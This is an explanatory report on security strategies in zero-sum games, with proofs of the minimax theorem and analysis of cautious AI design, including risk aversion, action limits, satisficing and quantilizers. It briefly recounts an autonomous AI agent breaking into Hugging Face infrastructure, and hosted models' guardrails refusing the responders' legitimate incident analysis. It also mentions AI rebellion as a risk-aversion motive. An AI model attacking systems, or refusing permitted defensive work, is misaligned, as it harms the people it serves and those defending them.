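# Security strategies in zero-sum games, and whether caution is optimal in AI conflicts

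## The question, the basic concepts and four kinds of caution

Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. In game theory, a security strategy is the plan with the best worst case. A player who adopts one assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging reply to any plan, and picks the plan for which that reply does the least damage. This is a cautious way to play, which raises the question of whether caution puts an AI system at a disadvantage against one that maximizes without restraint.

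In a conflict between exactly two players where one's gain is the other's loss, the worst-case plan is also the optimal plan, a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1928. A player who assumes the worst in such a conflict loses nothing against an opponent who maximizes. This is counterintuitive, because the unrestrained side never gives up a gain for safety and so seems to have the advantage. How far the result applies to actual AI systems depends on what "cautious" means and on whether the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

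In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines. The attacker had no usage policy to obey. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that "defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers. Restraint got in the defenders' way, but we need definitions to decide whether it was the kind of restraint that von Neumann's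 result covers.

### A game and its payoffs

Suppose a defender has two sites, A and B, and can guard only one of them. An attacker can strike only one, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender loses 3 if the attacker strikes A when it is unguarded, 1 if the attacker strikes B when it is unguarded, and nothing if the attacker strikes the guarded site. The attacker gains what the defender loses, so the table gives only the defender's payoffs.

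| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B | Defender's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Defender guards B | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The example appears in *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), a RAND Corporation primer on game theory, with two installations, one worth three times the other. Williams's table lists the value that survives, which is 4 if both installations stand and 3 or 1 if only one does. Subtracting 4 from every entry gives the table of losses above, and, as Williams notes, adding a constant to all the payoffs does not change how anyone should play.

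Formally, a game is a list of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, write this as

G = (N, A, u),

where N is the set of players, A the set of all combinations of actions, and u the collection of payoff functions, one per player. With the defender as player 1 and the attacker as player 2, u₁(guard A, strike B) = −1 and u₂(guard A, strike B) = 1.

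Williams counts each distinct set of interests as one player, so the four people in a bridge game, who form two fixed partnerships, count as two players. By this rule, a thousand AI agents working towards one goal are one player, and two agents with different goals are two players even if they run on the same machine.

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, its attitude to risk included. It is not a sum of money, an area of territory or a quantity of computing power, though any of these may influence it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the standard illustration. Most people would take a guaranteed payment of nearly a million dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, so the expected amount of money is a poor guide to what they want. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a player's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency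 conditions, then there are numbers for which the expected value is the right guide:

u(lottery) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ),

where the lottery yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, describes the same preferences.

Getting these payoffs right is harder than any later step. Williams imagines two cells of a table that both have an average value of zero. In one, the player wins or loses 1 on a coin toss; in the other, it wins or loses 1,000. A player who would be ruined by losing 1,000 is not indifferent between them, so a table that gives them equal values has the wrong payoffs. Williams also warns that the analysis applies to a real conflict only to the extent that the table represents that conflict adequately. The −3 in the two-site game therefore means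 that the defender minds losing A three times as much as losing B, on a scale where losing nothing is 0. A need not hold three times as many servers as B.

A zero-sum game is a game in which one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's:

u₁(a) + u₂(a) = 0 for every combination of actions a.

Two people playing poker for money come close to a zero-sum game. If one wins 10 dollars, the other loses 10, and the sum is zero. In Williams's example, the winner has to put a tenth of the winnings towards the drinks, so the winner gains 9, the loser still loses 10, and the game is no longer zero-sum. A game whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed total can be treated as zero-sum, because subtracting that total from one player's payoffs makes the sum zero. The label is meaningful only for two players, because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, any game becomes zero-sum if you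 add a dummy player whose payoffs offset the others'.

The opposite extreme from a zero-sum game is one where the players want exactly the same thing, such as two oncoming drivers on an unmarked road who must both keep left or both keep right. Most dealings between people, firms or states fall between these extremes. They are mixed-motive games, in which some outcomes are better for both sides than others.

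### Strategies, replies and guarantees

A pure strategy is the choice of a single action, a₁ ∈ A₁ for player 1. "Guard A" is one. A mixed strategy is a choice of action by fixed probabilities, written x for player 1:

x(a) ≥ 0 for each action a, and the x(a) add up to 1.

If player 2 uses a mixed strategy y, then player 1's expected payoff is the average over all the cells of the table, each weighted by the chance of landing in it:

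u₁(x, y) = Σ x(a) y(b) u₁(a, b), summed over all pairs of actions a and b.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin each night to decide which site to guard. If the attacker strikes A, the defender's expected payoff is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−3) = −1.5. If the attacker strikes B, it is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5. The coin toss has a worst case of −1.5, which is better than the worst case of guarding B every night (−3) but worse than that of guarding A every night (−1).

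Williams carefully answers the objection that leaving a serious decision to chance can look irresponsible. He replies that the player reasons about the payoffs and the odds, and uses the chance device only to carry out the result. Chance also gives protection that thinking alone cannot. Even an opponent who knows the defender's past choices and the exact odds cannot know where the guard will stand tonight, because the defender does not know either.

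A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent:

x is a best response to y if u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every x′.

A maximizer, in the sense of the opening question, is a player that always takes whatever raises its own expected payoff most. Faced with an opponent whose strategy it knows, it plays a best response. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. For two players,

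(x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if x\* is a best response to y\* and y\* is a best response to x\*.

No pair of pure strategies in the two-site game passes this test. If the defender guards A, the attacker does best to strike B. If the attacker strikes B, the defender does best to guard B. The attacker then does better to strike A, and the defender to go back to guarding A, so any equilibrium must involve mixed strategies.

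Best responses and equilibria both depend on what the opponent does. A security strategy (or maximin strategy) does not. It is the strategy whose worst-case expected payoff, over everything the opponent might do, is highest:

v₁ = max over x of [min over y of u₁(x, y)].

The number v₁ is player 1's security level, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Any x that guarantees v₁ is a security strategy. To find one, player 1 works out the opponent's most damaging reply to each x, then chooses the x for which that reply does the least damage. If only pure strategies were allowed, the defender would compare worst cases of −1 and −3 and guard A. But the definition also allows mixed strategies, some of which have a worst case better than −1, and a short calculation is enough to find the best one.

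This way of choosing is the standard one in game theory for zero-sum games. Williams says a player's sensible aim is to gain as much as possible "safely, in the face of a skillful opponent" whose goal is the opposite. He calls the theory conservative because it never relies on the opponent being ignorant or stupid.

A minimax strategy looks at the other side's payoffs. It holds the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible:

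x is a minimax strategy for player 1 if it minimizes [max over y of u₂(x, y)].

In a zero-sum game, minimax and maximin strategies are the same, because u₂ = −u₁ means that minimizing the opponent's best result also maximizes one's own worst result. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that, by the minimax theorem, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when one player plays a maximin strategy and the other a minimax strategy.

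Many writers therefore use "maximin" and "minimax" interchangeably. This is harmless in zero-sum games, but in other games, protecting oneself and limiting the opponent's payoff can require different strategies. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives an example in which a defender has three options. The defender's only minimax strategy uses each with probability 1/3, while the only maximin strategy uses them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The economists Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, observe that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to find a maximin strategy, but needs the opponent's payoffs to find a minimax strategy. This difference matters to anyone facing an AI system whose goals are unclear.

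### Four kinds of caution

"Caution" can mean at least four things: guarding against the opponent's worst move, aversion to risky outcomes, limits on permitted actions, and stopping at "good enough". The classical result concerns only the first. An AI system may well have one of these traits without the others, and they differ in how much they affect its payoff.

A player that guards against the opponent's most damaging move plays a security strategy, which is the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. The player doesn't estimate which reply is likely, and it keeps every action available.

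Aversion to risky outcomes is an attitude to chance, and it needs no opponent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have it towards resources, so that they would, for example, take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The hope is that even a system with bad goals would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on rebellion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, put a number on the attitude with a standard formula from economics, constant absolute risk aversion:

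u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where x is here an amount of wealth and α sets the strength of the aversion. The formula fixes a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent finds exactly as good as a gamble X:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)],

with E for the expected value. At α = 0.01 per dollar, the even chance of 100 dollars is worth about 38, so the agent accepts a sure 39 instead and refuses a sure 37. It is not afraid of all gambles. The same agent takes a 75% chance of 600 dollars over a sure 5. Because payoffs already include the attitude to risk, this kind of caution changes the numbers in the table of a game and leaves open the rule for choosing among its rows.

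Limits on permitted actions remove rows from the table. The player may choose only from a smaller set A₁′ ⊂ A₁, even if an excluded action would serve it better. A rule against ever guarding site A, for example, would delete the top row of the two-site game. The trouble at Hugging Face was of this kind, because guardrails ruled out the analysis. The hosted models did not reject it by comparing worst cases. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready beforehand.

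Stopping at "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing, means setting a threshold s and accepting the first strategy found that reaches it:

accept x as soon as its expected payoff is at least s.

The threshold can apply to the player's expected payoff or to the worst case. A defender in the two-site game who accepts a worst case of −1 can guard A every night without considering mixed strategies.

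## Computing a security strategy and proving it optimal

A defender who considers mixed strategies can guarantee more than −1 in the two-site game. Finding the best guarantee is a linear program, a problem of choosing numbers that maximize a linear quantity while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems, and small ones can be solved by hand.

### The linear program

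The unknowns are the probabilities x(a) of player 1's actions and the guarantee v:

maximize v

subject to Σ x(a) u₁(a, b) ≥ v for every action b of player 2 (summing over a),

with x(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and the x(a) adding up to 1.

Each opposing action has one inequality, which holds when player 1's mix earns at least v against that action. These inequalities also cover the opponent's mixed strategies, because player 1's expected payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against single actions, and an average is never lower than the lowest number in it.

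In the two-site game, let p be the probability that the defender guards A. The defender's expected payoff is −3(1 − p) if the attacker strikes A and −p if the attacker strikes B.

| Probability of guarding A | Payoff if attacker strikes A | Payoff if attacker strikes B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| 3/4 | −3/4 | −3/4 | −3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

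Raising p, the probability of guarding A, increases the defender's payoff against a strike on A and lowers it against a strike on B, so the worst-case payoff is highest when the two payoffs are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4 and a guarantee of −3/4. Guarding A every night guarantees only −1, so randomizing raises the guarantee by 1/4. If the losses are g at site A and h at site B, the same method gives p = g/(g + h) and a guarantee of −gh/(g + h).

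The attacker can solve the mirror-image problem, which is to find the mix y that holds the defender's best attainable payoff w as low as possible:

minimize w

subject to Σ y(b) u₁(a, b) ≤ w for every action a of player 1 (summing over b),

with y(b) ≥ 0 for every b, and the y(b) adding up to 1.

Let q be the probability of striking A. The defender then expects −(1 − q) from guarding A and −3q from guarding B. Both equal −3/4 when q = 1/4. So the attacker strikes the more valuable site only one night in four, because the defender usually guards it.

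Together, these two mixes prove that both are optimal. The defender's mix yields −3/4 whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's mix holds the defender to −3/4 whatever the defender does, so neither side can guarantee itself a better result. Anyone who doubts a claimed security strategy can ask for the opposing mix and check that the two guarantees are equal, using only multiplication and addition.

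*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) includes a formula that gives another check. Every table of payoffs contains a square part (possibly the whole table) whose determinant, divided by the sum of its cofactors, equals the value of the game. For the two-site table, the determinant is 0 × 0 − (−1)(−3) = −3 and the cofactors are 0, 3, 1 and 0, which sum to 4, so the value is again −3/4.

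Some games need no randomizing. The textbook chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* has this one, where the numbers are the row player's payoffs:

| | L | M | R | Row's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most that row can get | 6 | 3 | 5 | |

Row T guarantees the row player 3, and column M holds the row player to 3. These pure-strategy guarantees are equal, so T is a security strategy. In the two-site game, the pure-strategy guarantees differ. The defender can guarantee −1 by guarding A, but a defender who knew which site the attacker had picked would lose nothing. The gap between −1 and 0 closes only when both sides use mixed strategies.

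### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's theorem is that mixing always closes the gap. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

max over x of [min over y of u₁(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u₁(x, y)],

where x and y range over mixed strategies. The common number is the value of the game, v. The left side is player 1's security level, or what it gets if it has to reveal its mix first and player 2 then replies. The right side is what player 1 gets if player 2 has to reveal first.

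Half of the theorem is easy. For any x and y at all,

min over y′ of u₁(x, y′) ≤ u₁(x, y) ≤ max over x′ of u₁(x′, y).

Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee itself more than player 2 can hold it to, so the left side of the theorem is at most the right. This means that moving second is never a disadvantage. The hard part of the proof is showing that it is no advantage either.

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives a short proof of the hard half. In the proof, the two players play the same game repeatedly, and player 1 adjusts its mix by a simple rule after each round. The rule has low regret, meaning that player 1's average loss is close to that of the best fixed strategy it could have chosen with hindsight. The theorem follows from this in a few lines.

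It is convenient to work with losses between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest payoff in player 1's table and m the smallest, and set

L(a, b) = (M − u₁(a, b)) / (M − m).

If M = m, every strategy earns the same payoff and there is nothing to prove. Maximizing u₁ is the same as minimizing L. In the two-site game, L is 1 if a strike hits A while it is undefended, 1/3 if a strike hits B while it is undefended, and 0 otherwise.

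Player 1 has n actions and gives each a weight, starting at 1. In round t it plays each action with probability proportional to its weight, which defines the mix xₜ. Player 2 then chooses yₜ, possibly knowing xₜ. After the round, player 1 multiplies the weight of each action by

β^L(a, yₜ), for a fixed β between 0 and 1,

so actions that would have done badly shrink and actions that would have lost nothing keep their weight. With β = 1/2 in the two-site game and an attacker who always picks the most damaging site, the defender's probability of guarding A runs 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 0.76, 0.72 over the first five rounds. It is already moving around 3/4.

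To bound the regret, follow the total weight W. For any r from 0 to 1, β^r ≤ 1 − (1 − β)r, because the curve on the left lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Applying this to every weight shows that each round multiplies W by at most 1 − (1 − β)L(xₜ, yₜ). After T rounds,

W ≤ n × the product over t of [1 − (1 − β)L(xₜ, yₜ)].

But W is also at least as large as the weight of any single action a, which is β raised to the power Σₜ L(a, yₜ). Take logarithms of both bounds, use ln(1 − z) ≤ −z, and rearrange:

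Σₜ L(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ [ln(1/β) / (1 − β)] Σₜ L(a, yₜ) + ln n / (1 − β).

The factor in square brackets tends to 1 as β approaches 1. The last term does not grow with the number of rounds, so its share of the average vanishes. With β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / T)), Freund and Schapire obtain

average loss ≤ average loss of the best fixed strategy + Δ(T),

where Δ(T) = √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T.

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, Δ(T) is about 0.012. The bound holds for every single action and every fixed mixed strategy, because a mixed strategy's loss is an average of its actions' losses.

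Now let player 2 pick the most damaging yₜ in every round. Write x̄ for the average of player 1's mixes over the T rounds and ȳ for the average of player 2's. Both averages are themselves mixed strategies. Then

min over x of [max over y of L(x, y)]

≤ max over y of L(x̄, y)

≤ average over t of [max over y of L(xₜ, y)]

= average over t of L(xₜ, yₜ)

≤ min over x of L(x, ȳ) + Δ(T)

≤ max over y of [min over x of L(x, y)] + Δ(T).

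The first step holds because x̄ is one particular x. In the second, player 2 can choose a different reply to each round's mix, which hurts player 1 at least as much as a single reply to all of them. The equality holds because player 2 always chooses the most damaging reply. The regret bound gives the fifth line, and the last line holds because ȳ is one particular y. Since Δ(T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows, the first expression is at most the last one with Δ(T) removed. The easy half gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. Translating losses back into payoffs gives the theorem.

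The proof also produces approximately optimal strategies, since x̄ guarantees player 1 a loss at most Δ(T) above the lowest loss any strategy can guarantee. Conversely, *No Regret Algorithms from the Min Max Theorem* (2020) uses the minimax theorem to build a low-regret rule.

Readers who know linear programming can prove more quickly that the two guarantees are equal. The defender's program and the attacker's program are duals of each other, and the strong duality theorem says that a program and its dual have the same optimal value if each has a solution that meets its constraints. Both do here, because any mix meets the constraints if v is low enough or w is high enough. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives this derivation but prefers a half-page induction by the mathematician Loomis. In Loomis's proof, if the two optimal strategies make every inequality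 hold with equality, the guarantees are equal. Otherwise, the proof deletes a row or column that its player has no reason to use and applies the theorem to the smaller game.

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem before von Neumann solved it, and *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* records that Borel communicated the first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Von Neumann published his proof in 1928 and gave a completely different one in 1944, in the first coherent book on game theory, which he wrote with Morgenstern. Kjeldsen (2001) argues in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that in 1928 he did not yet see the theorem as a fact about linear inequalities. He did by October 1947, when George Dantzig came to explain his early ideas on linear programming. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured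 that it was equivalent to his own theorem. In 1951 Dantzig published a derivation of duality from the minimax theorem, but it had a gap, which von Stengel's paper closes.

### Equilibria, combinations and announcements

Equilibria depend on what the opponent does and security strategies do not, yet in a two-player zero-sum game the two coincide.

Let x\* be a security strategy for player 1 and y\* a security strategy for player 2. By the theorem, x\* guarantees player 1 at least v against any strategy, and y\* holds player 1 to at most v whatever player 1 plays, so u₁(x\*, y\*) = v. The pair is an equilibrium because player 1 cannot get more than v against y\*, and player 2 cannot push player 1 below v against x\*.

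For the other direction, take any equilibrium (x′, y′) and let e be player 1's payoff in it. Player 1 has no better reply to y′, so y′ holds player 1 to at most e. Player 2 has no better reply to x′, so x′ guarantees player 1 at least e. The best guarantee is v, so e ≤ v. The lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to is also v, so e ≥ v. Hence e = v, and both x′ and y′ are security strategies. Baez writes this argument out as a chain of inequalities in *Game Theory (Part 17)* and proves the converse in *Game Theory (Part 18)*.

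It follows at once that strategies from different equilibria can be combined. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, all four strategies are security strategies, so (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria too and have the same payoff v. Coordination games have no such property. For the two drivers on an unmarked road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria, but a driver who follows the first and one who follows the second will crash. A player in a zero-sum game never faces that problem. It can compute a security strategy by itself without guessing which equilibrium its opponent has in mind. Von Stengel has a small game where this matters, again with the row player's payoffs:

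| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The value of the game is 1. The column player can hold the row player to 1 by choosing Left every time, tossing a coin between Middle and Right, or mixing all three equally. The row player's only security strategy is to toss a coin between Top and Bottom, and the row player does not need to know which strategy the column player uses.

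The theorem also settles whether a cautious player has to keep its strategy secret. Suppose player 1 announces x\* and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. Player 1 gets v, which is what it would have got in equilibrium with simultaneous choices. As Freund and Schapire put it, one would expect the player who chooses last to have the advantage, and in these games it does not. (Outside zero-sum games, an announcement can help or hurt.)

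The player must keep the outcome of the random draw secret. A defender in the two-site game can publish the odds of 3 to 1, but if the attacker learns each night where the guard stands, it strikes the other site every time. The expected payoff is then ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−3) = −3/2, twice as bad as before. A defender who cannot keep the nightly draw secret does better to guard A every night and accept −1. An AI system can therefore publish its policy without harm in a zero-sum game, but a leaked random seed or a predictable random number generator can leave it worse off than the best fixed choice would.

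### What "loses nothing" means

The claim that a cautious player loses nothing can now be stated exactly. If x\* is a security strategy for player 1 and y\* one for player 2, then

u₁(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y, and u₁(x, y\*) ≤ v for every x.

The first inequality is the guarantee. The second shows that the defender gives up no expected payoff by securing it against an opponent who plays optimally, because no strategy earns more than v against that opponent. A maximizer in the defender's position that knows the attacker strikes A with probability 1/4 still expects −3/4, whether it guards A, guards B or mixes the two. Guarding A every night therefore gains it nothing, and its expected payoff drops to −1 if the attacker notices and switches to B.

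A maximizer playing as the attacker gains nothing from its lack of caution either. It knows the defender's odds and can search all its options for the most damaging reply, but the defender's strategy already accounts for that reply.

But v may be very low. In the two-site game the defender expects a loss even with optimal play, because it has one guard for two sites. Suppose the attacker becomes able to strike both sites on the same night. The defender then loses 1 if it guards A and 3 if it guards B, so its security strategy is to guard A every night, and the value falls from −3/4 to −1. That strategy is still optimal. The defender is worse off because the payoffs have changed, and no bolder strategy would help. An AI system with poor options can likewise lose badly while playing a security strategy, so a loss alone is not evidence that caution caused it.

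The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a security strategy earns the highest payoff against every opponent. If the attacker in the original game strikes A every night, a defender who knows this can guard A every night and lose nothing, while the security strategy still loses 3/4 on average. That strategy earns exactly −3/4 whatever the attacker does, so it gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes. Other security strategies do gain from an opponent's mistakes, but not always as much as possible. Row T in the earlier table earns 4 or 5 if the column player doesn't choose M, although row B would have earned 6 against L. How much a player gives up by using a security strategy depends on how far the opponent falls short of optimal play.

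The value is also an expectation, so on a given night the defender may guard B, suffer a strike on A and lose 3. A risk-averse player can still rely on the guarantee, because the payoffs already include the player's attitude to risk.

### When the theorem applies

The proof depends on there being only two players. It assumes that player 2 picks the reply that hurts player 1 most, which makes sense because player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses. With a third player, player 1's two opponents may want different things, and neither necessarily wants the outcome that is worst for player 1. Player 1 still has a security level, but its opponents may not hold it to that level, so a strategy that assumes they will may give up a lot of payoff.

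Both players also have to judge mixed strategies by expected payoff, because the proof averages payoffs over rounds and over actions at several points. A defender who judged a mix by the worst outcome it could produce would gain nothing from randomizing. Any mix that sometimes guards B risks a loss of 3, so the defender's best guarantee would again be −1.

The set of actions must be finite or, if infinite, well behaved. Long contests usually meet this condition, because each row of the table can stand for a complete plan for every situation that may arise, and a game with finitely many positions and moves has finitely many such plans. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces the standard conditions for infinite sets. Jean Ville proved in 1938 that zero-sum games have equilibria when each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and the payoffs vary continuously with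 both numbers. Irving Glicksberg extended this in 1952 to games with any finite number of players, continuous payoffs and compact sets of actions (roughly, bounded sets that include their boundary points).

Without compactness the theorem can fail completely. In 1945 Abraham Wald gave the example of a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever mix a player announces, the opponent can name a number large enough to win almost surely, so neither player can guarantee anything better than near-certain defeat.

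It can also fail when the payoffs jump. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game without a value, which has a military interpretation. Each side has one unit of force to divide between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. Player 2 also has half a unit stationed permanently on the second one. Let c be the share that player 1 sends to the first battlefield and d the share that player 2 sends there. After Sion and Wolfe's adjustment of the scale, player 1's payoffs are

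−1 if c < d < c + ½,

0 if d = c or d = c + ½,

+1 otherwise.

In the first case, player 1 loses both battlefields. In the third, each side wins one, which is the best player 1 can get against the larger army. The payoffs jump wherever the forces on a battlefield are equal, because a slightly larger force turns a tie into a win.

Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing c = 0, c = ½ or c = 1 with equal probability. That mix earns 2/3 if player 2 chooses d = 0 and 1/3 against every other d. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing d = ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can improve on its guarantee, so a gap of 2/21 remains. The order in which the players announce their mixes now matters, because player 1 gets 1/3 if it announces first and 3/7, or as close to it as it likes, if player 2 does. A cautious player that commits to its best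 guarantee in this game may give up some payoff.

Khan and colleagues trace the game's lack of a value to the point ½. Each player may want to send just under half its force to the first battlefield, and the outcome then depends on who can get closer to ½ without reaching it. If forces come in small indivisible units, the game is finite and so has a value by von Neumann's theorem. When both players have the same very small units, that value is 2/5. If player 2 can get closer to ½ than player 1, it is 1/3, and if player 1 can get closer, the same kind of calculation gives 3/7.

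Khan and colleagues prove that, under a broader definition of probability, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, including the Sion–Wolfe game. But some of that game's equilibria are worth 2/5 to player 1 and others 1/3, so it still has no single value. They conclude that fully specifying a game on a continuum requires saying which large finite game it is meant to represent. Computing power, money and troops come in units, so an actual contest over them has a value. But when payoffs jump at ties, that value may depend on how finely each side can divide its resources.

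## Checking which kind of caution the player has

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by guarding against the reply that would hurt it most, provided its opponent plays optimally. But limits on permitted actions, settling for a "good enough" outcome and aversion to risk can each lower a player's payoff, even if the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite order.

### Limits on permitted actions

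A rule that forbids some actions, or caps how often the player may use them, shrinks the set of mixes it can choose from. Write X for the set of all player 1's mixed strategies and X′ for the set that the rule leaves. The best guarantee under the rule is

v′ = max over x in X′ of [min over y of u₁(x, y)].

The guarantee v′ is never more than v, because every mix in X′ was available without the rule. If X′ contains a security strategy of the original game, that strategy still guarantees v, so v′ = v. Conversely, if v′ = v, then the mix that guarantees v′ is a security strategy of the original game. So the rule lowers the guarantee, by v − v′, exactly when it excludes every security strategy of the original game.

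The two-site game has only one optimal mix for the defender, which guards A with probability 3/4.

| Rule for the defender | Best permitted chance of guarding A | Guarantee | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A at most 90% of the time | 3/4 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Guard A at most half the time | 1/2 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Never guard B | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Never guard A | 0 | −3 | 2.25 |

Under the cap of one half, the attacker strikes A every night and the defender's worst-case loss doubles from 0.75 to 1.5.

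A rule can leave the best result a player can guarantee unchanged even if it forbids an action that an optimal player might use. In von Stengel's game with the columns Left, Middle and Right, the column player can hold the row player to 1 by always choosing Left or by tossing a coin between Middle and Right. The column player can therefore still do so if only Left or only Middle is banned. Banning both leaves only Right, and the row player then gets 2 by choosing Bottom.

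The opponent's optimal mix y\* gives a quick test of whether banning a single action lowers the player's guarantee. No action earns more than v against y\*, and a security strategy earns v against it on average, so a security strategy uses only actions that earn exactly v. Banning an action that earns less therefore leaves the guarantee unchanged. Suppose the defender could also patrol the road between the sites, which loses 1 wherever the attacker strikes. Patrolling earns −1 against y\*, less than v = −0.75, so a rule against it does no harm.

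The economists Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, set part of this as an exercise. Students have to show that prohibiting one of player 1's actions never leads to an equilibrium with a higher payoff for player 1, as long as the players' preferences are diametrically opposed. They then have to find a game without opposed preferences where it does. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

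| | Neighbour opens the gate | Neighbour shuts the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Raid | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raiding is better for the row player whatever the neighbour does, so the neighbour shuts the gate and both get 1. If a rule forbids raiding and the neighbour knows it, the neighbour opens the gate and both get 2. The rule lowers the row player's guarantee from 1 to 0, because the neighbour could still shut the gate, but the row player gains because the neighbour no longer wants to. A player cannot gain this way in a zero-sum game, because whatever the opponent gains by changing its behaviour, the player loses.

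### Stopping at "good enough"

A player who only wants a good-enough worst case, s, accepts any mix that guarantees at least s. If s is at or below v, such a mix exists, and the player's guarantee falls short of v by at most v − s. If s is above v, no mix can guarantee s, because the opponent can play y\*, which limits the player's expected payoff to v or less.

In the two-site game, a defender that aims for at least −1 can guard A with any probability from 2/3 to 1, while one that aims for at least −0.75 must guard it with probability 3/4. No probability guarantees −0.5, so a defender that insists on it must either search forever or bet on the attacker making mistakes.

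The aim must also be about the worst case. Suppose the defender believes that the attacker strikes A one night in ten. Guarding B every night then has an expected payoff of −0.3, which meets an aim of −1, but the defender may lose 3 every night if the belief is wrong.

A player may accept less than the best result because finding a good enough one can take less computing. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) studies games in which two players take turns moving a token between a finite number of states, and later costs count for less than earlier ones. Its algorithm for meeting a threshold ran faster than the standard method for finding the optimum and could handle larger games.

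A more elaborate version of "good enough" is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution D over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected payoff and picks at random from the best fraction q of the baseline. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes this as a closed formula. Each action above the cut-off gets probability

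Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and an action at the cut-off gets the probability that is left over. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the baseline, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer.

The following quantilizer calculation is original to this report. The defender in the two-site game has a uniform baseline, with probability 1/2 on each site. It ranks guarding A first if it thinks the attacker strikes A more than a quarter of the time, and guarding B first if it thinks the attacker strikes A less often than that.

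| q | Chance of guarding the top-ranked site | Worst-case loss if A ranks first | Worst-case loss if B ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With A ranked first, q = 2/3 happens to give the optimal mix. A smaller q makes the defender too predictable, and a larger one leaves A too exposed. But finding the right q takes as much knowledge as finding the optimal mix, and for some baselines no q works. If the baseline guards A 90% of the time, the defender guards A too often even at q = 1, and lowering q raises that share further.

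Taylor designed the quantilizer for a different danger, namely that the payoffs the designers wrote down leave out something they care about. Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0. No action's probability rises above D(a)/q, so

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the baseline.

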